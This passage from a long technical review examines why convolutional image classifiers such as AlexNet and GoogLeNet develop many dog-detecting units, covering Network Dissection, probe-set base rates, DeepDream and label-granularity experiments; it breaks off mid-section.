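Measuring a part's usefulness by blacking it out favours large parts, because blacking out a horse's torso removes much more of the horse than blacking out its ear. Large parts may also be easier to locate. A few small parts give clearer evidence that useful parts get detectors. The wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people cover only about 20% of the object but matter a lot for recognising it, and units located them with scores of around 60%.

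Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also switched off units in the network one at a time. On average, nine of the 256 units clearly affected the score for each kind of object. About 40% of these units responded to a nameable part, compared with 7% of all units. Units for parts are therefore unusually important to the network's answers. We can't tell from this why training produced them, since a part could be frequent, useful or both.

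The training set made a difference here too. Without the extra training on PASCAL VOC, the ImageNet network averaged 23.2% over the 105 parts, and a Places network averaged 18.1%. The researchers suggest that networks learn parts to the degree their task requires. But ImageNet's photographs usually show one object at close range, so the object's parts are also larger and more often visible than in photographs of whole scenes.

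An AlexNet trained from scratch on PASCAL VOC complicates the explanation from usefulness. It scored only 18.2%, compared with 24.2% for the pretrained network, although both learned the same task. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to the small size of PASCAL VOC. If they are right, a part can be useful for the task and still go largely undetected because the network has seen too few images. The comparison can't show whether the network needed more images of those particular parts or just more images in general.

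### What changes with the training set

Network Dissection made it possible to compare many more networks. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of five designs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), trained on ImageNet or on Places. Overall, the networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a scene contains several objects, so a network that identifies scenes can use detectors for many of them.

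All the dog units in a network count as one unique detector, so an ImageNet network can have a surplus of dog units and still have fewer unique detectors than a Places network. Its total may be lower partly because many of its units detect the same kinds of thing, but the comparison does not establish this.

In ResNet-152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, the number of units for an object had a correlation of only 0.08 with how closely those units outline it, so having more units does not mean that each one matches the object better.

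Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units added many unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help to identify scenes. The second explanation would fit the idea that usefulness decides which detectors form, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

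Networks retrained on a second dataset give more direct evidence that the training set affects dog detectors. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places. One unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, after its best label had changed to "white" and "crystalline". Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When a network went from Places to ImageNet instead, several units became dog detectors, including one that had first responded to hair.

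Fewer than half of the layer's 256 units changed concept after the switch in datasets. From ImageNet to Places, 139 units kept their concept, and from Places to ImageNet 135 did. Of the 117 units that changed in the move to Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. So what a unit detects depends partly on what it detected before, not only on the last dataset.

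Dog units appeared when the network began training on ImageNet, and some disappeared when it stopped. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two separate networks, because the researchers changed the dataset and watched individual units change. But it cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of usefulness, because moving from Places to ImageNet adds both many more photographs of dogs and 118 labels that require telling dogs apart.

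### Dog units in GoogLeNet and later networks

Researchers have examined dog units most closely in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports many units for dog-related features, including heads, and calls this unsurprising because the network must distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. This explanation relies on usefulness, but the paper doesn't test it against frequency or give the total number of dog units.

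The catalogue of units that accompanies *Feature Visualization* includes a unit for dogs' eyes in one layer, a unit for dogs on leashes in a later layer, and a unit for snouts in the layer after that. It also mentions many wheel detectors in the same layer as the unit for leashed dogs. Frequency could explain these detectors, since wheels appear in the photographs of so many vehicle classes, but so could usefulness, since wheels help to recognise all of those vehicles.

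Features for people are also hard to attribute to either frequency or usefulness alone. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that activations that look like people raise the scores of classes such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". People appear often in the photographs, although they aren't labelled, and they are also a clue to the objects they hold or wear.

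Olah and colleagues traced how some of the dog units work together. Over three layers, one set of units detects dog heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each set lowers the other's activations, which sharpens the difference between the two directions. Units in a following layer combine the two sets and respond to a head facing either way.

A count of dog units would include units from every step of this process. Some of them distinguish left-facing heads from right-facing ones, which would help the network recognise dogs even if ImageNet had only one dog class. A high count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is separating breeds. The count can also overstate how much of the layer is reserved for dogs, since some of GoogLeNet's dog units also carry information about cars.

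No one seems to have published a count that compares dog features with those for other categories in newer networks. Sparse autoencoders could in principle provide one. Researchers who applied them to GoogLeNet found additional curve detectors that weren't visible as single units, so counting units may miss dog features too. But work from 2025 and 2026 on vision models hasn't established how the number of features for a category changes with its share of the training images.

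### Why DeepDream pictures fill with dogs

DeepDream alters a picture to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responds to in it, then repeats the process on the altered picture. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe the resulting feedback loop in *Inceptionism*. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first pass makes it look more like one, so the bird units respond more strongly on the next pass. After enough passes, a detailed bird appears.

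This feedback can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose a patch of cloud weakly activates three dog units and one teapot unit. Strengthening the layer's response will tend to add more dog features than teapot features, so the next pass starts from a patch that looks more like a dog. Random shapes have more chances to start this process in a layer with many dog units. But the feedback can make the share of dogs in the pictures much higher than the share of dog units in the layer, so we can't use the pictures to estimate the share of dog units.

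Mordvintsev and colleagues say animals appear in their pictures because the network was "trained mostly on images of animals". They don't name the dataset, but if they mean the thousand ImageNet classes, "mostly" is a little too strong, since 398 of those classes are animals. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* similarly attributes the dogs to their 12% share of the dataset.

The training set clearly matters. When Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and used a network trained on Places, the pictures filled with architecture instead. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* adds that a network trained on cars also produces different pictures. But both the photographs and the labels changed in these comparisons, as they did for the networks that switched datasets.

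Frequency alone does not explain which objects appear most in DeepDream pictures. According to the essay, ImageNet has many classes of household objects, but these appear less than animals do, perhaps because household objects have little in common visually. Birds all have eyes and beaks, so one feature can help with every bird class, while a football, a saxophone and an umbrella share almost nothing. If this is right, a category's share of the images matters mainly when its classes look alike, as the dog classes do to an unusual degree.

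The pictures also depend on things other than how many units each category has. Early layers produce strokes and simple patterns, so dogs appear only when the user selects a later layer. The starting picture also affects what appears. In the examples from Mordvintsev and colleagues, horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves turn into birds and insects. People also chose which pictures to share, and they may have found a landscape full of dogs' faces more striking than one full of less familiar shapes.

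The same researchers found that a network had learned an unlabelled object as part of a class. When they generated pictures of dumbbells from noise, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. In such training photographs, the arm would be both frequent and useful for predicting the label, so we can't tell from the generated pictures which of the two led the network to learn it.

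## Are these units really detectors, and can the test images distort the count?

The count of 15 dog units in AlexNet is based on the photographs that activate each unit most. A unit can pass that test and still miss most dogs, or respond to many things that are not dogs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that this is normal and that the hidden layers of image classifiers (those between input and output) contain no object detectors. Part of their evidence, like any comparison between dogs and umbrellas, depends on how common each object is among the test images.

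### Hits and false alarms

A unit *fires* on an image if its activation is above a chosen threshold. Its *hit rate* for a concept is how often it fires on images that contain the concept, and its *false-alarm rate* is how often it fires on images that don't. A unit is a perfect detector if some threshold gives it a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%.

Gale and colleagues looked for such units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They took the 721,536 training photographs that the network classified correctly and recorded the activations of 233 units in the last convolutional layer and 4,977 units in the two layers after it. They then compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one ImageNet class, including these:

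- the share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to the class, which approximates the precision that Zhou and colleagues used
- the gap between the unit's mean activation for the class and for all other images, divided by the sum of the two means
- the share of the class's photographs that activate the unit more than any photograph from another class does
- informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at the threshold where this difference is largest

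The measures disagreed widely. In the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, while 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the gap between means. No unit separated a class completely from the rest. The unit that came closest had a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies, but only 8% of the monarch images activated it more than any non-monarch image did.

Another monarch unit had 59 monarchs among the 60 photographs that activated it most. A threshold that selected just those 60 detected 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the lower threshold that maximised informedness, the unit fired on many more monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images it fired on showed something else.

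That last figure is the share of images a unit fires on that are not monarchs, which differs from the false-alarm rate defined above. It is high largely because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, has a false-alarm rate of at most 9%, because its hit rate cannot exceed 100%. But 9% of the 720,295 other images is about 65,000, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs. False alarms could therefore make up about 98% of the images on which it fires, slightly below the reported figure of over 99%. If half the images were monarchs, that share would be at most 8%.

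Gale and colleagues grant that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One moderate standard they consider requires some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The monarch unit with an informedness of 0.91 fails the second condition in their image set but would meet it if half the images were monarchs.

Most of their measures also test single classes and can overlook a unit for dogs in general. If such a unit responds equally to all breeds, its top 60 photographs may include dozens of breeds, and no single breed will have high precision. Volunteers all saw objects in the images generated for one unit in the last convolutional layer, which was labelled "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the largest gap between means was "monitor".

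Gale and colleagues did test one broader category, buses, which cover three ImageNet classes. They took units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 and ran 100,000 photographs through the networks, 300 of which showed buses. For each unit, at least 40 of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed no bus. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the best Network Dissection score for buses had no buses in its top 100. One VGG-16 unit had 53, whereas 100 random photographs would include fewer than one on average. That unit is a poor bus detector by itself, but a photograph that strongly activates it is much more likely than a random one to show a bus.

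### Why weak units can still be useful

Later layers combine many units, so a single unit only has to change the odds that an image shows a dog. Suppose a unit fires on 60% of dog images and 5% of others. It is 12 times as likely to fire if the image shows a dog, so its firing multiplies the odds of a dog by 12. If 1% of images show dogs, one unit firing raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 12 to 99, a probability of 11%. With two units the probability is 59%, and with three it is 95%. This assumes that the units' errors are independent, and units that respond to the same fur would raise the probability less.

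Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, provide some evidence that units act as detectors in four networks trained on ImageNet. They used units from the last hidden layer to sort photographs from another collection into 46 kinds of object. With one unit per kind, accuracy was between 40% and 63%, compared with about 2% for guessing. Requiring ten units per kind to be active together improved accuracy in three networks, in one case from 40% to 86%, but lowered it in AlexNet from 44% to 31%. A trained linear layer, which could weight all the units, reached 92% to 98%. So single units did far better than chance, but most of the useful information was in their combination.

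*Ablation* tests whether the network uses a unit. Researchers set the unit's activation to zero, run the test images again, and record how much accuracy changes for each class. Gale and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Zhou, Sun and others in which removing the most selective units tended to reduce accuracy more on the matching classes than on other classes. They also cite Morcos and colleagues, who found that highly selective units were not especially important for a network's performance.

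These results need not conflict. If removing a unit halved the accuracy for one of 1,000 classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. Ablation can also understate what a unit contributes, because a network with 15 dog units may lose little accuracy when one is removed.

Gale and colleagues make a good case that these units are not detectors, if a detector must be able to classify objects on its own. But a count of dog units can use a weaker definition, where a dog unit is one that fires much more often on dogs than on other images. That definition is hard to apply equally to every category.

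### How the share of dogs changes the count

Let *h* be a unit's hit rate for dogs, *f* its false-alarm rate, and *b* the share of probe images that show dogs, also called the base rate. Of the images on which the unit fires, the share that show dogs is

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

For the unit that fires on 60% of dog images and 5% of others, precision is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.044), or 62%, when dogs make up 12% of the probe set. It falls to 0.006/(0.006 + 0.0495), or 11%, when they make up 1%. Two other common scores also fall when dogs are rarer. In the table, intersection over union is calculated over whole images, not pixels.

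| Dogs in the probe set | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dogs among images that fire the unit | Intersection over union | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60% | 5% | 62% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 11% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 5% | 6% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The unit is the same in every row, but a test that requires most of the images activating it to show dogs would count it as a dog detector only in the first row. The same network can therefore seem to have more dog detectors when probed with ImageNet photographs than with a balanced set.

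This could have affected the count of 15 dog units. About half of the 200,000 photographs in that probe set showed objects. If these were spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, about 12,000 showed dogs and about 100 showed umbrellas. To reach the required 46 matches among its top 60 photographs, an umbrella unit would need almost half of the umbrella photographs, while a dog unit would need only 0.4% of the dog photographs.

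More dogs in the probe set can lower the count as well as raise it, because Network Dissection always marks 0.5% of all positions for each unit. If dogs covered 6% of the pixels, a unit whose marks all fell on dogs would score at most 0.005/0.06, or about 0.08. If dogs covered more than 12.5%, no unit could reach the 0.04 cut-off for dogs.

### One network, two probe sets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the probe set matters. It applied Network Dissection to one ResNet18 trained on scenes, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of the Broden collection. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, about the same difference as between the first and last rows of the table.

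Of the 123 units that passed the cut-off with both probe sets, 60 got very different labels from the two sets according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Most of these cases are not explained by units responding to two unrelated things, since only 7 of the 69 units reached the cut-off for both labels.

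In the full list of labels, 13 of the 123 units are detectors for birds, cats, horses or sheep with Pascal, but none is a detector for any animal with ADE20k. The number of bus detectors falls from 11 to 2, partly because some of them get the label "car" with ADE20k.

Yet no unit on the list is labeled "dog", even when Pascal is the probe set. A large share of dogs in the probe set does not automatically produce dog detectors in a network trained on scenes. But the list leaves out units that passed with only one probe set, so it could be missing some dog units.

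The two sets differ in more than their base rates. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the training images, but one with the same mix of categories as ImageNet would again be 12% dogs. A probe set for comparing categories should contain photographs similar in style to ImageNet's, with equal numbers from each category.

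### Scores that do not depend on the base rate

INVERT, the labelling method that Bykov and colleagues introduced, avoids part of the problem. It uses the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it:

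$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(a(x_{\text{with}}) > a(x_{\text{without}})\big)$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.5. Adding more dog images of the same kind to the probe set does not change the expected score for "dog".

INVERT labels a unit with the concept that has the highest AUC, and it can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Bykov and colleagues applied it to four networks using 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 per class. The best label was usually a single class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. To get broader labels, they set a minimum *concept fraction*, the share of the images that a label covers.

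For one ResNet18 unit, the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When labels had to cover at least 1% of the images, the label became roughly "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", with an AUC of 0.82. This minimum therefore affects whether a researcher counts the unit under trucks or under vehicles in general.

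Setting a minimum concept fraction also affects categories unequally. Without a minimum, INVERT may label a general dog unit with a single breed. With a minimum of 1%, "dog" is allowed as a label, but "umbrella" is too rare to be used on its own. The minimum thus makes the result depend on the base rate again.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found another weakness in this use of AUC. They removed half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score of a correct label, but INVERT's score fell noticeably for only 53% of units. If 0.1% of images contain umbrellas, removing half the labels lowers a perfect umbrella unit's AUC from 1 to 0.99975, a smaller drop than the 0.001 they required. If 12% contain dogs, a perfect dog unit's AUC falls by about 0.03. The score is therefore better at exposing overly narrow labels for common categories than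 for rare ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues also added wrong labels at random. A score based only on the most activating images never fell in this test, so it cannot distinguish "dog" from a broader label such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. Five of the 18 scores, including correlation and intersection over union, passed both tests. These five are better for choosing a label for one unit, but as the table shows, they do not fairly compare categories with different base rates.

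### Tests of labels in 2025 and 2026

Even a score that does not depend on the base rate is harder to estimate for a rare category. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives bounds on the sampling error. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the bound for AUC is about 0.02 for a category that makes up 12% of the set and 0.19 for one that makes up 0.1%.

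They also drew 100 random resamples of a probe set and used each one to relabel units in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect. But every resample came from the same collection, so this stability does not mean that a unit would keep its label with another collection, as the two labellings of the ResNet18 units show.

Adding images of unfamiliar concepts can also change a unit's best label. Bykov and colleagues studied a ResNet18 unit whose best label was "African chameleon". When they added 100 pictures with Chinese or Latin watermarks to the 50,000 images, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

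*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested unit labels on new pictures from Google Images. A unit passed if at least 80% of the pictures of its labelled concept activated it, and 32 of 64 units in an InceptionV3 network did. Passing is weak evidence for a label if the unit also responds to many other pictures. A "snowy mountain" unit passed with 95% but also responded to 53% of other pictures. If snowy mountains made up 1% of a probe set, only about 2% of the pictures that activated this unit would show one.

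### What a fair comparison would require

To compare dogs with another category, researchers would need the same number of probe images for each, with objects of similar size and visibility. They could set each unit's threshold so that it fires on, say, 1% of a shared set of background images, and then compare hit rates. The background set should include images easily confused with each category, such as wolves for dogs and parasols for umbrellas. Otherwise, a unit that responds to fur could be counted as a dog detector.

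The categories should also be similarly broad. "Bird" or "vehicle" is a better match for "dog" than "umbrella", and a unit that responds to only one dog breed should count the same way as one that responds to only one kind of bird. Repeating the count with photographs from another collection would show how much of the difference depends on the probe set.

If the available images are unbalanced, researchers can correct for this by using the same base rate *b* for every category when they calculate precision. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this to compare how well networks learn different concepts. The correction cannot make up for having too few images of a category, such as only a handful of umbrella photographs.

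Comparing two networks on the same probe set is safer than comparing two categories in one network. When Zhou and colleagues continued a Places network's training on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. The probe set stayed the same, so its share of dogs cannot explain the change.

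## What changes when the same images are given finer or coarser labels?

Researchers can train two networks on the same photographs and change only the labels, giving dogs 118 breed labels in one case and a single label in the other. Dogs then make up the same share of the images for both networks. The standard ImageNet network cannot provide this comparison.

These experiments hold constant each category's share of the images, but not the number of images per class. Merging the dog breeds into one class keeps every dog photograph but raises the class size from about 1,300 images to about 150,000. With a fixed set of images, changing the number of classes always changes their average size.

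The loss function shows what merging removes. In a network with breed labels, the probability of "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of all the breeds, so the loss for a photograph of a beagle splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(\text{beagle}) = -\log p(\text{dog}) - \log p(\text{beagle} \mid \text{dog})$$

When a dog photograph is labelled by breed, the loss is the sum of a penalty for giving probability to classes other than dogs and a penalty for giving probability to the wrong breeds. Merging the breeds into one dog label removes the second penalty. Suppose a network gives all its probability to dogs but spreads it evenly over the 118 breeds. With breed labels, its loss is log 118, or about 4.8, and training continues to push it towards features that separate the breeds. With one dog label, its loss is already 0.

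A network trained with breed labels merged into "dog" may still learn something about breeds, because a feature that detects a pug's flat face also helps it recognise pugs as dogs. We would need to measure how much it learns.

### A thousand labels or 127

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNets from scratch on ImageNet-1k's photographs with the labels merged to different degrees. To judge how well the features from this first stage (pretraining) *transfer*, or can be reused on another task, they trained each network further on a new dataset (fine-tuning) and measured how well it did there. The new tasks were finding 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC photographs, naming what people in PASCAL photographs were doing, and sorting SUN photographs into 397 kinds of scene.

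They used WordNet to merge the labels in two ways. The first joined all classes that shared a parent, then repeated the step on the result, producing sets of 918, 753, 486, 79 and 9 labels, among others. The second cut the WordNet tree at a fixed distance from its root, giving 127 labels.

| Pretraining | Finding objects (PASCAL) | Naming scenes (SUN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels | 58.3 | 52.2 |
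| 127 labels | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None | 41.3 | 35.7 |

The PASCAL column shows mean average precision, the SUN column shows accuracy, and the last row comes from earlier papers. Pretraining with the 127 labels gave about 84% of the improvement over no pretraining that the thousand labels gave on PASCAL, and about 79% on SUN.

The network with 486 labels lost 1.7 points on finding objects and 0.8 on scenes, and gained 0.6 on actions. The networks with 918 and 753 labels beat the one with a thousand on both scenes and actions. Huh and colleagues suggest that too many classes may hinder the learning of general features, but gaps this small are weak evidence. They repeated the PASCAL fine-tuning three times and ran the scene task once, and they don't report repeating the pretraining.

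The 127 labels are much coarser than their number suggests. Sixty-five were already among the original thousand, so the other 62 cover 935 classes, about 15 each. One of the merged labels appears to be "mammal". If it covers every mammal, it includes the 118 dog breeds, the 93 classes of wild mammals that Luccioni and Rolnick counted and five kinds of cat, which together make up more than a fifth of the training images. This network would then never have had to distinguish dogs from cats, or one terrier from another, during pretraining.

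Huh and colleagues also tested the features without any further training. They took a photograph from a class the network had not been given as a label, found the photographs with the most similar activations in a late layer, and checked whether these came from the same fine class. The network trained on 127 labels did about 15% worse on this test than the one trained on all 1,000 (they don't specify whether this means percentage points). A network can therefore learn much of the information needed to tell fine classes apart without fine labels. The 15% is an average over hundreds of classes, and although one of their two illustrations is a giant schnauzer, they give no separate figure for dogs.

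A network trained on fine labels can also learn broad concepts. Huh and colleagues measured how often the network trained on the thousand classes got the broad category right and how often it got the exact class right. A large gap between the two means that its mistakes tend to stay within the category, such as confusing one bird with another. They found a large gap for mammals, birds and fruit, but not for tools or home appliances.

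This fits the DeepDream essay's suggestion that household objects have too little in common to share features. But the measure partly reflects how alike the classes look, since a network would confuse two breeds that look nearly the same even if it had no feature for dogs in general.

### Twenty thousand labels or 38

*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, a later study by Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), found a much larger effect. The researchers started from ImageNet-21k, which has 12.7 million training photographs and 21,843 labels, and made coarser sets by replacing each label with the category a given number of steps above it in WordNet. They trained a ViT-B/16 on each set. This network is a *vision transformer*, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using the others.

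They then tested every network on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, both by fine-tuning the whole network and by freezing it and training only a new last layer (a linear probe).

| Labels in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% | 75.7% |
| 519 | 77.5% | 69.0% |
| 160 | 75.5% | 63.7% |
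| 38 | 72.8% | 57.4% |

The same type of network trained on ImageNet-1k alone reaches 77.9%. Pretraining with 519 labels on about ten times as many photographs did not improve on this, while pretraining on the same photographs with 21,843 labels added 4.6 points.

The linear-probe results in the last column better show what the features contain after pretraining, because the probe cannot change the features. From the finest to the coarsest labels, accuracy falls by 24 points with the probe but by only 10 points after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the thousand classes evidently adds much of what coarse pretraining left out, so a study that reports only fine-tuned results will understate how much the labels affected the pretrained features.

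The experiment has some weaknesses. Hong and colleagues pretrained only one network per label set. They tried four learning rates for fine-tuning, and the three coarsest label sets did best at the highest one, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap in the middle column. WordNet's branches also differ in depth, and in the set of 38 labels, any photograph whose original label is fewer than nine steps below the root is labeled with the root itself. Some of the loss at the bottom of the table may therefore come from grouping photographs that have nothing visible in common, rather than from having fewer labels.

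### Why the results look so different

Huh and colleagues call the effect of merging labels small, while Hong and colleagues stress that ImageNet-21k's finest labels gave better results than any coarser set. The drops they report differ less than these conclusions suggest. An eightfold reduction, from 1,000 labels to 127, lowered AlexNet's scores by 2.8 points on objects and 3.5 on scenes. A nearly tenfold reduction, from 21,843 labels to 2,281, lowered the vision transformer's score after fine-tuning by 2.3 points, and going from 2,281 to 160 lowered it by another 4.7. The scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that AlexNet was much less sensitive to merging labels than the vision transformer.

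The contrast arises partly because the studies compare their losses with different gains from pretraining. On PASCAL, a network without pretraining scores 17 points lower, so a loss of 2.8 points is small by comparison. ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million labelled photographs, from which a network can learn most of what it needs. Pretraining added at most 4.6 points there, and using coarser labels eliminated that entire gain.

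Fine-tuning explains more of it. All three of Huh and colleagues' transfer tasks involved fine-tuning, which can repair features. When they instead retrained only the last layer of each merged-label network to recognise the original thousand classes, the number of pretraining labels affected accuracy much more than it had in the transfer tasks. This agrees with the linear probe results on the vision transformer. Huh and colleagues suggest that tests with little or no fine-tuning might better show how general the features are.

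The target task matters too. Sorting ImageNet-1k requires telling 118 breeds of dog apart, so a network whose pretraining ignored breeds starts at a disadvantage. PASCAL has only one class for dogs. SUN has 397 classes, but they are kinds of scene, and knowing dog breeds does little to help tell a kitchen from a bedroom. The fineness of the target cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the vision transformer also benefited from fine labels on a target with only two classes, described below.

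The effects of architecture and the amount of data are harder to assess because the two studies differed in both. Huh and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have too little capacity to benefit from more labels. Hong and colleagues found that fine labels also helped two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so the benefit is not limited to transformers.

The amount of data probably limits how far splitting can go. Hong and colleagues divided the classes of ImageNet-1k into 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 smaller ones by grouping photographs with similar CLIP features. A ResNet-50 pretrained on these labels did no better on the original thousand classes, with an error between 23.4% and 23.8%, against 23.3% without the split. They attribute this to having too few images in each new class. However, dividing the classes at random gave almost the same errors, so the CLIP-based labels may have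 added nothing the network could use.

Fine-tuning and the choice of target probably explain most of the disagreement between the two sets of numbers, though this is only my rough estimate.

### Fine labels for a coarse question

Several experiments train classifiers on fine labels and test them on broad ones, which rules out the possibility that fine labels help only because the test requires fine distinctions.

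Hong and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify whether photographs from ImageNet-21k showed a living thing. A network trained on this task from the start had an error rate of 7.9%. Pretraining on 38 labels reduced the error to 7.6%, pretraining on 519 reduced it to 7.0%, and pretraining on all 21,843 reduced it to 6.6%.

These figures all come from fine-tuned networks, and without fine-tuning the result reverses. When only a new last layer was trained, the network pretrained on 21,843 labels was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the network that had trained on living things from the start. Training on fine labels had produced features that were useful for the broad question, but not in a form that let a single weighted sum answer it.

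In their experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, they kept the images the same and varied the labels over a wider range. They pretrained ResNet-34s on half a million photographs, labelled with either the 11 broadest groups or one of several finer levels of the biological classification. They then fine-tuned every network to recognise the 11 groups.

| Labels in pretraining | Error on the 11 groups |
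|---|---|
| 11 | 5.25% |
| 51 | 5.10% |
| 273 | 4.83% |
| 1,103 | 4.79% |
| 4,884 | 4.82% |
| 6,485 | 4.84% |

Hong and colleagues describe the error curve as U-shaped, but the rise within the table is no larger than the variation between runs. The rise is clearer in ResNet-50, where the error goes from 4.20% with 1,103 labels to 4.33% with 6,485. It is clearest when every photograph has its own label, which gives the ResNet-34 an error of 6.54%. In that case the network can fit the labels only by memorising details irrelevant to the 11 groups.

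The number of labels matters less than whether they follow visible differences. Random labels gave errors of 6.1% to 6.6% however many there were, which is worse than using the 11 groups throughout. Labels made by clustering CLIP's features within each of the 11 groups gave errors of 5.1% to 5.4%, and clustering the whole collection gave 5.4% to 5.6%. None of these did as well as the finer levels of the biological classification. So there is little reason to expect that randomly splitting ImageNet's dogs into 118 classes, with beagles and pugs in every class, would produce better dog features.

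In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on fine labels and, without fine-tuning it, converted its predictions into broad labels (so "Siamese" counted as "cat"). They then compared its accuracy with that of a network trained directly on the broad labels. In one test, which used 13,000 ImageNet photographs of five breeds of dog and five kinds of cat, accuracy in distinguishing dogs from cats was 92.7% after training on the two broad labels and 94.7% after training on the ten fine ones. For fruit and vegetables, training on fine labels raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.2%.

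On both of these tests, a network trained with fine labels on about 40% of the images also did better than one trained with broad labels on all of them. Dividing a category into finer labels can therefore help even when the number of images stays the same.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with an example in which every cat in the training photographs has visible whiskers and no dog does. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can rely on whiskers alone, and will then fail on a cat whose whiskers are hidden. If the network has to separate Siamese from Persian cats, it must also learn about ears, coats and faces, which it can use when the whiskers are hidden. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simplified two-layer network.

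A network with ten outputs has more weights than one with two, which might explain its higher accuracy, so Chen and colleagues added an extra layer to the network with broad labels. The extra layer slightly lowered accuracy on dogs and cats and made almost no difference on fruit and vegetables. The benefit of fine labels also disappeared when they corrupted those labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, the network told animals from vehicles with 98.4% accuracy when trained on the two broad labels and 99.2% when trained on the ten fine ones. Accuracy with fine labels fell to 98.1% when they randomised a tenth of them within each broad group.

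Chen and colleagues also regrouped CIFAR-10's ten classes arbitrarily. One grouping put cats, deer, cars and planes in one group and the other six classes in the second, which separated several pairs that look alike, such as cats and dogs. Fine labels raised accuracy by 2.8 points with this grouping, compared with 0.8 points when the groups were animals and vehicles. They conclude that fine labels help more when the broad groups are easy to confuse. However, fine labels removed a similar share of the errors in both cases, 42% with the arbitrary grouping and 49% with animals and vehicles.

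The gain from fine labels may shrink as the number of broad classes grows. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 photographs in 100 fine classes, fine labels added 2.7 points with five broad classes, 2.0 with ten and almost nothing with 15 or 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many broad classes already has to learn enough features. But adding broad classes also changed which objects the network had to recognise, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

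### A hundred breeds under one label

Long and colleagues changed how finely dogs were labeled, whereas the other studies changed whole label sets. They chose 100 of ImageNet's dog classes at random and trained ResNet-50s from scratch. One network had a separate label for each of the 100 classes. The other had a single label for all of them, plus 99 randomly chosen non-dog classes, so both networks had 100 labels.

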